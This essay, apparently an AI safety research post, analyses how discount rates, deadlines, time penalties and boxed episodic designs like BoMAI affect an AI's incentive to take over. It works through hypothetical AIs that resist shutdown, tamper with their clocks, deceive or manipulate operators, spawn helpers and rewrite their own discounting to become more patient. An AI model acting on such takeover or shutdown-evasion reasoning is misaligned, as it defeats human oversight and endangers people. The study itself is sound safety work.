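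The model also keeps the shutdown risk and the losses from fighting constant. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that both would change if an AI could build its own industry in space. It would need human suppliers at first, so an early fight would cut it off from factories and parts it couldn't yet replace. As it became more self-sufficient, humans would have less power to switch it off. A far-sighted AI might then prefer to cooperate, because cooperating would make it independent sooner.

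If this is right, making an AI more patient doesn't always make it more likely to fight. But Potapov's argument is qualitative, and the project might take from several decades to a century. The cooperative AI would also end up outside human control, so humans would still need it to have acceptable goals. So the argument weakens the claim that patience leads to conflict more than it weakens the case for impatience.

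### Plans that cost nothing to start

So far, the AI has always had to give something up to pursue a takeover. But unless it has a hard cutoff, it always gives a distant reward some weight, so it will start even a very long plan if it gives up nothing by doing so. In the paperclip example, the AI would start the week-long takeover if it had to give up less than 0.0002 of a paperclip to do so. For an AI that makes one paperclip a minute, that is about a hundredth of a second's work.

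Saklakov's short-sighted agent has the same weakness. It stays peaceful only because it would lose a step's reward by fighting. If it could collect that reward while fighting, it would get the same reward as before without the risk of shutdown, so fighting would be worthwhile at every γ above zero.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a more general result that supports the same conclusion. This theorem, by Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent that can enter a room on its right, enter a room on its left or shut itself down. Going right leaves it the most options and shutting down leaves it the fewest. The theorem implies that, at any discount rate and under most ways of picking the agent's goal at random, going right is at least as likely to be the best choice as going left, which is at least as likely to be best as shutting down. Impatience makes an agent less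 willing to give up immediate reward for future options, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to options that require no such sacrifice. Avoiding shutdown is still far from disempowering humanity, and the paper notes that Turner and colleagues suggest the connection without arguing for it at length.

The best reply to this objection is that almost every action, even sending an email or copying a file, takes time that the AI could spend on paperclips. Developers can shorten the half-life until losing even a tiny fraction of a paperclip is enough to deter the AI. Halving it in the paperclip example would reduce the value of the week-long takeover from 0.0002 of a paperclip to about 10⁻³⁵. Even if the first step of a long plan didn't reduce paperclip production, the AI would have to keep working on the plan, and it would be just as impatient tomorrow.

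That reply doesn't cover ties. If two ways of doing a job are equally quick and one leaves the AI with a useful password, even a tiny interest in the future will lead the AI to choose that one.

Small advantages like this could add up. The paperclip AI won't start a takeover that needs 168 hours, but it will finish one that needs less than 143. If its ordinary work, or somebody else's, completed the first 25 hours of the plan, the AI would carry out the rest with the same preferences as before, because the takeover would now be short enough to be worth the wait. Developers would have to watch how close the AI is to being able to take over, as well as whether it is trying to.

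### Power that grows faster than the discount

An AI might also become powerful without planning far ahead. A commenter on EulersApprentice's post imagined an AI that tries only to make as many paperclips as possible in the next few minutes, then repeats this. If the best way to do that also brings it more machines, money or influence, both its power and its output could grow exponentially. Discounting wouldn't slow this down, because each step is worthwhile for its immediate results.

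Discounting deters a slow takeover better when the AI has to choose between using its power and increasing it. Suppose that spending an hour on gaining power multiplies the AI's later output by g. The delay also multiplies the value of that output by the hourly discount factor γ, so the AI chooses to wait only if g × γ is more than 1. At γ = 0.65, its output would have to grow by more than 54% an hour. It would therefore have to double in less than about 1.6 hours, the time it takes discounting to halve the value of a reward.

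Factories don't grow that fast, but software might for a while if the AI could copy itself onto other computers. The growth would also have to last long enough to make the wait worthwhile.

A hyperbolic AI has no such threshold. Its discount weights fall by a smaller percentage each hour, so any steady rate of growth eventually outpaces them. With k = 0.54, power that grows by just 1% an hour makes waiting worthwhile after about 24 days. This is another reason to prefer the exponential curve, since developers can at least compare its half-life with the fastest growth they think possible.

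Neither curve helps if the AI can produce results and gain power at the same time. Developers would then need to limit what it can acquire, or train it not to acquire more than a task requires.

### Long shots and time travel

An AI may also consider plans that will almost certainly fail but would produce an enormous number of paperclips if they worked. A low chance of success shortens the wait needed to deter an exponential AI, but only slightly. A one-in-a-million chance takes off 20 half-lives, so a prize of 10³⁰ paperclips at those odds still needs a wait of 80 half-lives. If the AI thought that some unknown physics might give it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ paperclips, the same chance would be worth waiting up to about seven months for, even at a discount rate of 35% an hour. Limiting the total value of paperclips, as in aphyer's variant, removes the attraction of these gigantic prizes.

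An agent that discounts the future may also have reason to seek payoffs in the past. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that discounts by 10% a year and gives time travel a 0.1% chance of being possible. After about 70 years, a result has only about a thousandth of the weight it would have had at the start. Going back and achieving it then would be worth about a thousand times as much, which makes up for the 0.1% chance. Armstrong argues that from that point on, the agent's best plan is to look for a time machine. Consistency doesn't prevent this, because the agent's younger self would agree with the plan.

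A steeper discount makes the moment come sooner. It comes after 16 hours at 35% an hour, and after three seconds at 90% a second, a rate that Armstrong says some designs might use.

One commenter objected that the chance of useful time travel is hundreds of orders of magnitude below 0.1%. A lower chance only delays the problem, because exponential discounting eventually offsets any fixed probability, however small. At a discount rate of 35% an hour, making the chance 100 orders of magnitude smaller postpones the search for time travel by about 22 days.

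Another commenter objected, more convincingly, that the agent's decision to search should depend on how much an hour of searching would raise its chance of going back, not just on whether time travel is possible. If searching wouldn't raise that chance, the agent has no reason to search, however valuable a time machine would be.

Armstrong's remedy is to keep changing the agent's preferences as time passes, so that past results never count for more than present ones. The developers would repeatedly set the weights on past dates to zero or something small. They would also compensate the agent, in its own terms, for anything it lost by the change, so that it had no reason to resist. For an exponential agent, these changes don't affect any choice between future results.

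Armstrong admits that, under this remedy, the agent could still build other agents to research time travel and bring resources back to the present, where results count in full. He suggests a limit on how much value the agent can get at any one moment, which developers could relax for later dates. Time travel is a remote worry, but the example shows how much a steeply discounting agent could gain from any way of making results arrive earlier.

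### Harm that arrives later

The same low weights apply to disasters. If an AI makes one paperclip an hour and discounts by 35% an hour, all the paperclips it could make after the next 24 hours are worth less than 0.0001 of a paperclip to it now. It would therefore take an action that destroys the world in 24 hours if doing so gained it a single extra paperclip now.

A commenter on the 2019 post gave a smaller example, in which the AI throws a brick at you because it wants to throw a brick and doesn't care that the brick will hit your face two seconds later. EulersApprentice was content with that outcome, reasoning that a thrown brick is much better than an AI patient enough to take over the world, and that it gives developers evidence of what is wrong with the AI's goals and how to fix them.

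This is a good answer for a prototype that can do only a little damage. It fails if the AI can quickly cause large, irreversible harm, such as by releasing a pathogen, because nobody could use the evidence in time. So developers would still need to restrict what an impatient AI can do, and those restrictions couldn't rely on the AI caring about what happens later.

Hyperbolic discounting deters a slow takeover more strongly than exponential discounting does. An AI that discounts hyperbolically puts infinite value on an endless income, so it would accept a large immediate loss to protect its future. But the same concern for the future gives it a reason to take over. Neither curve separates the deterrent from the motive, because both weight an outcome by its delay, regardless of whether it is good or bad.

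### What the designer gives up

At a discount rate of 35% an hour, a result that takes an eight-hour working day has about 3% of the weight of an immediate one. If the AI could choose when to stop, it would rather immediately hand over something a twenty-fifth as good. Developers can lengthen the half-life to get better work, but to deter a takeover with a prize of 10³⁰, they must keep it below a hundredth of the time the takeover needs. If the fastest takeover would take a week, the limit is about 1.7 hours, and the AI would discount the result of any longer task by more than half.

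Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a more general version of this trade-off. Under some conditions on an agent's preferences, the more patient it is, the more it will give up to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. One of his examples is an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should be patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. But if it also gets nothing from a step in which it finds no facts, it will give up 50 facts at the first step to stop humans from shutting it down before the second, when it can find 101.

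Steep discounting would also make it harder to strike a deal with an AI that turned out to have bad goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such AIs to admit their misalignment, help with safety research or not sabotage it. Much of this work is hard to judge at the time, so most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the deal. Redwood Research notes that this won't work for an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources now.

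Delay only modestly increases the payment needed to deter a moderately patient AI. In one of Forethought's examples, a payment with a present value of $394 is enough to persuade a risk-averse AI to do good alignment research instead of rebelling. The AI gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and gives the humans a 51% chance of paying. If it discounts by 10% a year and has to wait five years to be paid, the payment must rise to about $633.

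For an AI that discounts by 35% an hour, a payment would have to be about $12 million after one day, or about $10³⁴ after a week, to have the same present value. This comparison is rough because the same impatience would make a slow rebellion less attractive, so developers might not have to pay the AI to stay peaceful. But they could no longer use deferred payment to motivate careful work that nobody can check for years. Delayed threats, such as a shutdown next week, would also lose their force because the AI would discount them just as steeply.

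Immediate payments would still work. Redwood Research recommends them for cases where an AI can show at once that a deal has improved its behaviour, and aphyer's test is in effect such a deal, trading 10 paperclips for knowledge of what the AI wants. A small immediate payment would be enough to win an impatient AI's cooperation, but it would also be enough for anyone else who could reach the AI and pay sooner.

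## Fixed deadlines and rolling windows as hard cutoffs

Unlike an AI that discounts steeply, one with a hard cutoff eight hours away is willing to spend a whole working day on a better answer, but it is also willing to wait that long for a takeover.

### How the two cutoffs differ

Suppose developers start two agents on Monday, one with a fixed deadline on Wednesday night and one with a rolling window that covers the current day and the next two. The table shows the weight each agent gives to a reward on each day.

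| Agent | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline, choosing on Monday | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed deadline, choosing on Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rolling window, choosing on Monday | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rolling window, choosing on Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Monday the two agents have the same preferences, but by Tuesday the rolling window includes Thursday, whose weight changes from 0 to 1. A time-consistent agent's later weights must be a multiple of its original ones, and no multiple of 0 is 1, so the rolling-window agent is not time-consistent. The deadline agent is, because its weights never change. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) draws the same distinction and gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason.

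Suppose both agents can choose between a reward of 1 on Wednesday and a reward of 100 on Thursday. On Monday, both plan to take the 1. The deadline agent does so, but on Tuesday the window agent switches to the 100. Hyperbolic agents also abandon their plans, but for sooner rewards. Switching to a later reward is worse for developers who want an AI to ignore distant prizes.

A practical drawback of the fixed deadline is that someone has to choose the date in advance. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that people usually don't know an agent's lifetime beforehand, because how long they are willing to run it often depends on how good its output is.

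### A reward that is always one step away

Lattimore and Hutter use an example to show how badly a rolling window can go wrong. An agent can collect a reward only once. The reward is worth 1/2 if the agent takes it on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. The agent has a two-step window, so it cares only about the current step and the next one.

On the first step, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 on the next step, and waits. On the second step, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 on the next step, and waits again. It always intends to collect the reward on the next step, so it never collects it. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on the third step, because the growth after that no longer makes up for the delay. An agent with a fixed deadline at step 10 waits until step 10 and collects 10/11.

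In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a planning agent with hyperbolic discounting behaved this way. It kept taking a small immediate reward while planning to go after a larger one later.

The same delay could postpone a takeover, but developers would be unwise to count on this. If an AI with a rolling window had a better chance of success after each extra day of preparation, it might put off the attempt each day until the next.

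The agent delays endlessly only because it doesn't realise that it will change its mind. Lattimore and Hutter work out what the same agent does if it foresees its later choices. In one equilibrium, it collects on even-numbered steps and waits on odd ones. It takes the 2/3 on the second step because otherwise it would not collect until the fourth, which is outside its window. In the only other equilibrium, it collects on odd-numbered steps, so it takes 1/2 immediately. Neither equilibrium involves endless delay, and an AI capable of taking over the world could probably predict its own behaviour in this way.

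For the AI to keep waiting, the prize also has to keep growing. If the AI learned that its developers would fix a security hole it needed tonight, it would gain nothing by waiting until tomorrow and would act today. It might have spent months preparing by then, so the delay would have made its attempt more dangerous.

Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have serious problems, presumably because most games don't reward waiting in this way. Most takeover plans may not reward it either.

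### What a cutoff deters

With a hard cutoff, the size of a late prize doesn't matter. If the deadline is 24 hours away, the week-long takeover in the paperclip example is worth nothing to the AI, even if the prize were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ paperclips. Developers therefore need to estimate how soon the AI could take over the planet, but not what it could do with it.

A cutoff also handles ties better than a smooth curve. Suppose two methods are equally quick, but one would leave the AI with a password that is useful only next month. An AI with a one-day deadline has no preference between them, though it might still pick up the password by chance.

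A cutoff, however, does not deter takeovers that would finish before the limit. A takeover that finishes in 23 hours and 59 minutes is worth the full 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips, and one that takes two minutes longer is worth zero. An AI whose plan slightly overran would therefore have an enormous incentive to speed it up. For an AI that discounts by 35% an hour, saving two minutes raises the takeover's value by only about 1.4%.

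How short the limit must be depends on what the AI can do. If an AI has good goals, a longer horizon is better. Shortening it makes the AI's behaviour worse at first, because the AI starts to use up resources that people will need later. The horizon has to be much shorter before the AI becomes too short-sighted to do great damage. A few days might be short enough for a modest system, but a very capable one might do terrible harm within hours, and then even a limit of a few seconds would be risky.

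The AI also has to be certain about the limit, because uncertainty can turn a hard cutoff into a smooth one. If it doesn't know exactly when its deadline falls, the weight it gives to a date is the probability that the deadline comes later. A one-in-a-million chance that the deadline is more than a week away would make the week-long takeover worth 6 × 10²¹ paperclips. If the chance of reaching the deadline were constant from hour to hour, the weights would be exponential, as they are with a constant risk of death.

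### An oracle and a one-day trader

The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies a fixed deadline to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. After a set time, the oracle's utility drops to zero and stays there. In the post's account of deception, the AI has worked out a deceptive strategy by time t₁ and starts to benefit from it at a later time t₂. Between t₁ and t₂, it gives up some utility for later gains. If the deadline falls before t₂, the AI gives up that utility and gains nothing in return.

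The post also suggests that if the deadline falls between t₁ and t₂, the oracle might tell people about the strategy, since it can't use the strategy itself. Such an oracle might help to monitor other AIs. But it would need a reason to speak up, such as a reward for useful warnings given before the deadline, and it might earn that reward just as well by inventing a convincing plot. A cutoff also doesn't prevent quick deceptions, such as a false answer that earns a good rating within the hour.

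Another proposed AI would maximise the money in a bank account for one day and then maximise the probability of shutting itself off. Its proposer expects it to have less reason to resist shutdown or make itself more capable, since the benefits of both usually come slowly. It might still make hidden copies of itself, but the copies would have nothing to gain after the day ended.

One critic objected that this AI doesn't really have a short horizon, because it only switches to a new goal of being off when the day ends, and that the surest way to achieve that goal might be to destroy everyone who could turn it back on. The proposer replied that the AI gets its reward for shutting down once, whether or not it stays off, so it has no incentive to control what people do afterwards. This is a good answer if developers can specify the reward that precisely, but rewarding the AI for being off instead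 of for switching off would bring the problem back.

### Charging the AI for its time

Developers often don't know in advance when further work on a task will stop being worthwhile. A time penalty lets the AI decide. It chooses a stopping time T along with its plan, and maximises

U(T) − λT

where U(T) is a score for the state of the world at time T, and λ is the cost of each hour. The score must have a lower limit U_min and an upper limit U_max.

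These limits restrict how long the AI will run. If it stops immediately, it gets at least U_min. If it runs until T, it gets at most U_max − λT. Running that long can be worthwhile only if U_max − λT is at least U_min, which gives

T_max = (U_max − U_min)/λ

With scores from 0 to 100 and a penalty of 2 points an hour, the AI will never plan to run for more than 50 hours, and it will usually stop much sooner. Suppose the score starts at 0 and every five hours of honest work halves the gap between it and 100. After about 14 hours, another hour would add less than 2 points, so the AI stops with a score of about 86. Subtracting the time penalty of 28 leaves about 58.

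The bound is weaker if the AI can decide when to stop as it goes along. Suppose that each hour it can make an attempt that has a 10% chance of raising the score from 0 to 100. Each attempt is worth 10 points on average and carries a penalty of 2 points, so the AI keeps trying until it succeeds, however long it has already been running. It needs 10 hours on average, but has about a 0.5% chance of running past 50. In this case T_max limits only the AI's average running time, and developers who want a strict limit would have to make the AI commit to a stopping time at the start.

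We can infer little about takeovers from the bound. In the honest-work example, an AI that could guarantee a score of 100 by seizing control would prefer to do so if it took less than about 21 hours, because its discounted score would then be more than 58. Raising λ would lower this time limit, but the AI would also stop its honest work sooner, and with a large enough λ it would be safe only because it did nothing.

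Penalizing delay also gives the AI a reason to hurry, which a deadline doesn't. Suppose its task is to produce a widget, and ordering the parts normally takes three weeks. By seizing weapons and holding the world to ransom, it might force a factory to finish the widget in days. An AI with a deadline a month away could do equally well either way, but one that loses reward for every hour it takes would prefer the ransom.

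### A deadline tied to a door

All of these limits depend on how fast a takeover could be. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) avoids this by ending the AI's horizon with an event. Its design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

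BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until its rewards are final. Even a world takeover that needed only a second would therefore gain it nothing, which no discount curve based on elapsed time can guarantee.

But the AI has to believe this. Cohen and colleagues describe an AI that considers whether its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. Experience alone would not rule this out, because the stored number always matches the operator's reward during normal operation. The AI might then trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change the number.

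Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about a thousand times less likely initially. They assume that an accurate model in which BoMAI's reward depends on its effects outside the room needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, they prove that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

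The theorem covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also admit that the algorithm would need far too much computation to run. Their evidence for the memory assumption is modest: the better programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

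BoMAI has a reason to keep the operator in the room, because it loses the rest of its reward if the operator leaves. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the forum post about the design, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, BoMAI would get more reward by saying no, because the operator would stay. Shorter episodes would reduce this incentive, since BoMAI would have less reward to lose.

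BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since BoMAI has no other way to act on the world. This defense fails if BoMAI has persuaded the operator rather than openly threatened them. The same commenter worried that BoMAI might win high rewards by teaching the operator an appealing but harmful set of ideas, which the operator would then spread. The post's author thought a catastrophe was unlikely because BoMAI would have no reason to make the ideas spread, and that developers could correct the design after each failure. The commenter answered that every new attempt would be another chance to produce a truly dangerous idea. BoMAI's design removes its motive for causing harm outside, but it could still cause harm through what it does to get its reward.

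Without a sealed room, the AI may have to work out when its episode ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an AI that wants a high reward for its current episode. Such an AI has almost no time to take over if it expects a reward as soon as it finishes one small job, but taking over could be a good way to get that reward if it thinks of its whole deployment as a single episode.

### As the deadline approaches and after it passes

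An agent with a fixed deadline never reverses its plans, but its attitude to risk can change as time runs out. Suppose an AI earns 1 unit an hour and can attempt a theft that has a 50% chance of gaining it 5 units. If the theft fails, its developers switch it off. With 20 hours left, the AI would on average gain 2.5 units from the attempt and lose 10 units of future earnings, so it doesn't try. With less than five hours left, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so it does. A test run early could therefore make the AI look safer than it would be near the deadline.

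*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a similar effect in agents that must survive on a limited budget. Short horizons can make them seek risk, while long ones make them neutral or cautious. In one example, the agent stopped choosing the risky action once its horizon reached a length somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. An AI with a rolling window doesn't have this problem, because it always has the same amount of time ahead of it.

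Once the deadline has passed, every plan is worth zero to the AI, so it has no reason to choose one over another. Lattimore and Hutter's definitions don't cover this case, since they require an agent to give at least one future date some weight. An AI with no preferences could still be harmful if it is left running, because any small incentive its developers overlooked could determine everything it does.

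The AI may also be unsure whether the deadline has passed. Its actions can affect its score only if the deadline hasn't passed, so it acts as if there is still time, even when there almost certainly isn't. Its behaviour becomes stranger as the remaining scenarios in which there is still time become stranger. If it is 99.9% sure that the day is over, it will plan for the one-in-a-thousand case in which its clock has run fast, regardless of the effect on everyone else. A more reliable clock would reduce the problem, but the AI might then try to tamper with the clock.

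One remedy is to reward the AI for being off at time T. Anything it had built to carry on its work would have to be off too, since the AI could otherwise create a powerful helper and switch itself off. In the version proposed for the time penalty, the AI gets the extra reward if a person at the start, shown the world as it would be at time T, would agree that the AI and all its helpers were off and the world was in no greater danger. The AI might then try to make the world look safe instead of making it safe, though a penalty for every hour would discourage elaborate tricks.

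Helpers are a problem even when the AI isn't trying to escape its deadline. Exact copies would share its cutoff, but a simpler tool might not, and adding an off-switch would take time away from the AI's task. If it built fast-replicating machines to finish a job by midnight, it wouldn't care what they did afterward. It could also pass a goal to AIs that have no deadline. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the website Hugging Face.

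### Whether one-day agents would work for one another

The owner of the one-day trader will probably want to make money tomorrow too, and so will run a new copy every morning. Each copy will do better if the previous one left it in a good position, for example by setting up a profitable trade. A series of short-sighted agents might therefore learn to act like one far-sighted agent, which could also accumulate power.

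One side of this debate compares a trader that maximises its profit for the day with one that maximises profit over ten days, assuming that another copy of itself will take over each morning. Over a hundred days, the second kind should make more money per day, because each copy benefits from the work of those before it. Developers who selected agents by daily profit might therefore end up with the second kind.

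The other side replies that Monday's agent has no reason to help Tuesday's. Tuesday's agent can't repay the help. It can also see what Monday's agent did, take advantage of it and leave nothing for Wednesday's. This is right about an agent that cares only about today and reasons from that goal. But the first argument is about which agents the selection process keeps, and an agent can habitually help its successors without expecting anything in return.

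Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. Defecting always gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per step, and one that always defects scores −½. The agents had γ = 0, so they should have ignored the next step and defected.

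Agents with a standard learning algorithm almost always defected. But when the researchers trained large groups of agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Agents that had cooperated on the previous step tended to have higher scores, so the selection process copied them.

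Cooperation could also appear without selection between agents. In three of five runs with Q-learning, another common algorithm, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation followed by cooperation, which scored 0, and defection followed by defection, which scored −½. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting, even though switching to defection would always have scored more immediately.

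These are tiny agents in an artificial game, but the result supports the worry about daily traders. An owner who kept whichever trader earned the most over several months would select agents in much the same way, even if each trader had learned only from a single day's profit.

Krueger and colleagues partly solved this problem by repeatedly moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's favours benefited a different agent. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most cases, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small groups. The method didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where selection had led the programs to change their users' interests faster.

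Later agents may also be able to reward earlier ones. Redwood Research describes an AI that helps with a future takeover because it expects whoever takes over to reward it afterwards. A cutoff based on dates should prevent this, since the reward would come after the deadline. A cutoff based on episodes might not, if the AI counts any reward that someone later assigns to its episode.

The trader's owner could avoid much of the problem by running a different agent each day, so that no agent's habits benefited its own copies. But the owner would then lose the profits from planning ahead, and a competitor with a far-sighted agent would earn more.

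## What a self-modifying agent would do to its own discounting

Designers who choose a discount curve for an AI settle only how it starts out. An AI that can edit its own code, or train its own replacement, can also change how much later results count. A hyperbolic agent has little reason to make itself exponential, and the change it would prefer makes it far more patient than its designers intended. People who discuss impatient AIs online often say instead that such a system would rewrite a hyperbolic curve into an exponential one and leave an exponential curve alone. If they were right, the choice between the two curves would hardly matter for an AI that can rewrite itself.

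### Why an agent would rewrite itself

The hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1 + t) plans on Monday to wait for 30 on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes it will take 16 instead. If it foresees this switch and judges it by Monday's weights, it has a reason to prevent it. Waiting is worth 2 units more by those weights, so the agent will alter its later self if it can do so in a way that loses less than that.

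A naive agent sees no reason to modify itself, because it expects to wait for the 30 anyway. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch, and Miller and Yampolskiy argue that it cannot, by definition, be content to want something else tomorrow. An agent's preferences include how it weighs Tuesday against Wednesday. If it were content on Monday for its later self to apply different weights, those would already be its weights on Monday, and the two selves would not disagree.

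Some philosophers doubt that an agent has to care about what its later self will want. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent may abandon a goal without making any mistake. In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she never neglects a goal she has at the time, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second.

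A critic in the forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and is choosing something that will prevent it. For a discounting agent, the critic has the better argument, because the agent adds up the results on all future dates using its present weights. A reward on Wednesday counts in that sum whether or not Tuesday's self will care about it. An agent that asked only whether each action served its goal at the time could let its goals lapse, but it would not be maximising the sum. Southan, Ward and Semler also claim only that reason permits an agent to drop its goals, and don't predict that it will.

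The limit of 2 applies to one choice, but a single rewrite covers every later choice. Suppose the agent expects the same offer every day for a week: 16 that day or 30 the day after. Judged on Monday, a rewrite that makes its later selves wait each time is worth about 12. If the offers never stop, the gain has no upper limit, because the weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity. So a hyperbolic agent that expects a long life should be willing to give up a great deal for the change.

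Rewriting the discount weights is also more reliable than promising to wait. On Tuesday, the unaltered agent values the reward of 16 at 16 and the reward of 30 at only 15, so it would give up as much as 1 to escape any arrangement that Monday's self had made. A penalty for backing out must therefore exceed 1 to work. If Monday's self has changed the weights, Tuesday's self also prefers to wait and has no reason to back out.

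### What a hyperbolic agent would become

The belief that the agent would turn exponential seems to combine two ideas. One is the slogan that only exponential discounting is consistent, which is true of sliding schedules but not of anchored ones. The other is that a capable AI will make its own preferences consistent. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and others can take its money by betting against it. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for all such weaknesses in itself, including ones nobody has yet exploited, and to remove them if that doesn't take too many resources.

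This gives a hyperbolic agent a reason to become consistent, but several kinds of schedule would make it so. On Monday it gives Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and it would like its later selves to keep using them. An exponential curve can't reproduce these weights. With γ = 2/3, it matches the ratio between Tuesday's and Wednesday's weights but gives Thursday too little weight compared with Wednesday. Offered 7 on Wednesday or 10 on Thursday, the exponential self would take the 7, since on Wednesday the 10 is worth only 6.7 to it. Monday's self would prefer the 10 (2.5 against 2.3). Raising γ to 3/4 would correct that choice but make some choices between Tuesday and Wednesday wrong. Turning exponential might still be better than doing nothing, but having its later selves keep Monday's weights would be better still.

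That option, which Miller and Yampolskiy derive, is to freeze the present curve to the calendar. Once m units of time have passed since the change, the agent gives a result t units ahead the weight

1/(1 + k(t + m))

Miller and Yampolskiy write this for k = 1. The sum t + m is the time from the change to the result, so each date keeps the weight the agent gave it when it made the change. Like any agent with an anchored schedule, it then carries out its original plans.

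The trouble for the safety proposal is how the half-life grows. After m hours, the weight of an immediate result is 1/(1 + km), and a result has half that weight when

1 + k(t + m) = 2(1 + km)

which gives t = 1/k + m. The half-life starts at 1/k and lengthens by an hour for every hour that passes.

The hyperbolic AI that discounts the first hour by 35% has a k of about 0.54 per hour. If it never changes itself, its half-life stays just under two hours, and it will wait at most 17 hours for a prize ten times as large as what it can have now. The table shows what happens if it freezes its curve.

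| Time since the change | Half-life | Longest wait for a tenfold prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 day | 26 hours | 10 days |
| 1 week | 7 days | 64 days |
| 1 year | 1 year | 9 years |

A hyperbolic agent would freeze its curve because it is impatient only about the near future. On the first day, it gives a result 13 months away only about 8% less weight than one 12 months away. It wants its later self to discount that extra month by the same small amount, but an unaltered later self would refuse to wait anywhere near a month, even for a prize ten times as large. Freezing the curve makes the later self act with the patience the agent had on the first day.

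A hyperbolic AI is already willing to wait years for a planet. Its one advantage is that it turns down slow schemes with modest gains, and it loses that advantage after freezing its discount curve. Consider a 30-day scheme that multiplies the AI's reward by ten. The unaltered AI values the scheme at 0.03 times the immediate reward, but a year after freezing its curve, the same AI values it at 9.2 times the immediate reward. Developers who tested the AI on the day of the change would notice no difference, because its weights on that day are the same as before.

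### Rolling windows and exponential curves

A self-modifying agent with a rolling window has a reason to turn it into a fixed deadline. With a three-day window, the agent plans on Monday to take a reward of 1 on Wednesday, but it knows that on Tuesday it will decide to wait for a reward of 100 on Thursday instead. Thursday is outside Monday's window, so on Monday the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of reward to prevent the switch. If it freezes the weight it gives each day, it will go on ignoring Thursday, and its window will end for good on Wednesday night.

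This would also stop the agent from endlessly postponing a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. If an agent with a two-step window froze its weights on the first step, it would collect 2/3 on the second. Likewise, an AI that kept putting off a takeover until tomorrow would then have a last day on which to attempt it.

For developers who fear slow plans, a window that closes at a fixed time is better than a discount curve that flattens. But they may have wanted a worker that looks one day ahead and runs for years. On its first morning, that worker could modify itself to care about nothing after midnight, and it is uncertain what such an AI would do once its deadline has passed.

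An agent that discounts exponentially gains nothing from anchoring its discount curve to a fixed date, because it makes the same choices whether it measures delay from that date or from the present. It wouldn't make the change if doing so had any downside.

### Why an agent might leave its curve alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an inconsistent agent might not rewrite itself, at least at first. One is that its creators might have prevented it from altering its preferences, probably to protect goals they thought were safe. The same barrier would preserve the inconsistency. Omohundro expects such barriers to fail against a capable AI, which could build another agent to do the forbidden computation or run a new layer of software on top of its protected code.

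The agent might also dislike the change itself. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an agent to someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but is annoyed when such people put strangers ahead of their families. Removing the annoyance would make the marriage happier, but it would also mean becoming someone who doesn't mind neglect. An AI's goals may conflict in similar ways, and it may tolerate the conflict because resolving it would mean giving up something else it values.

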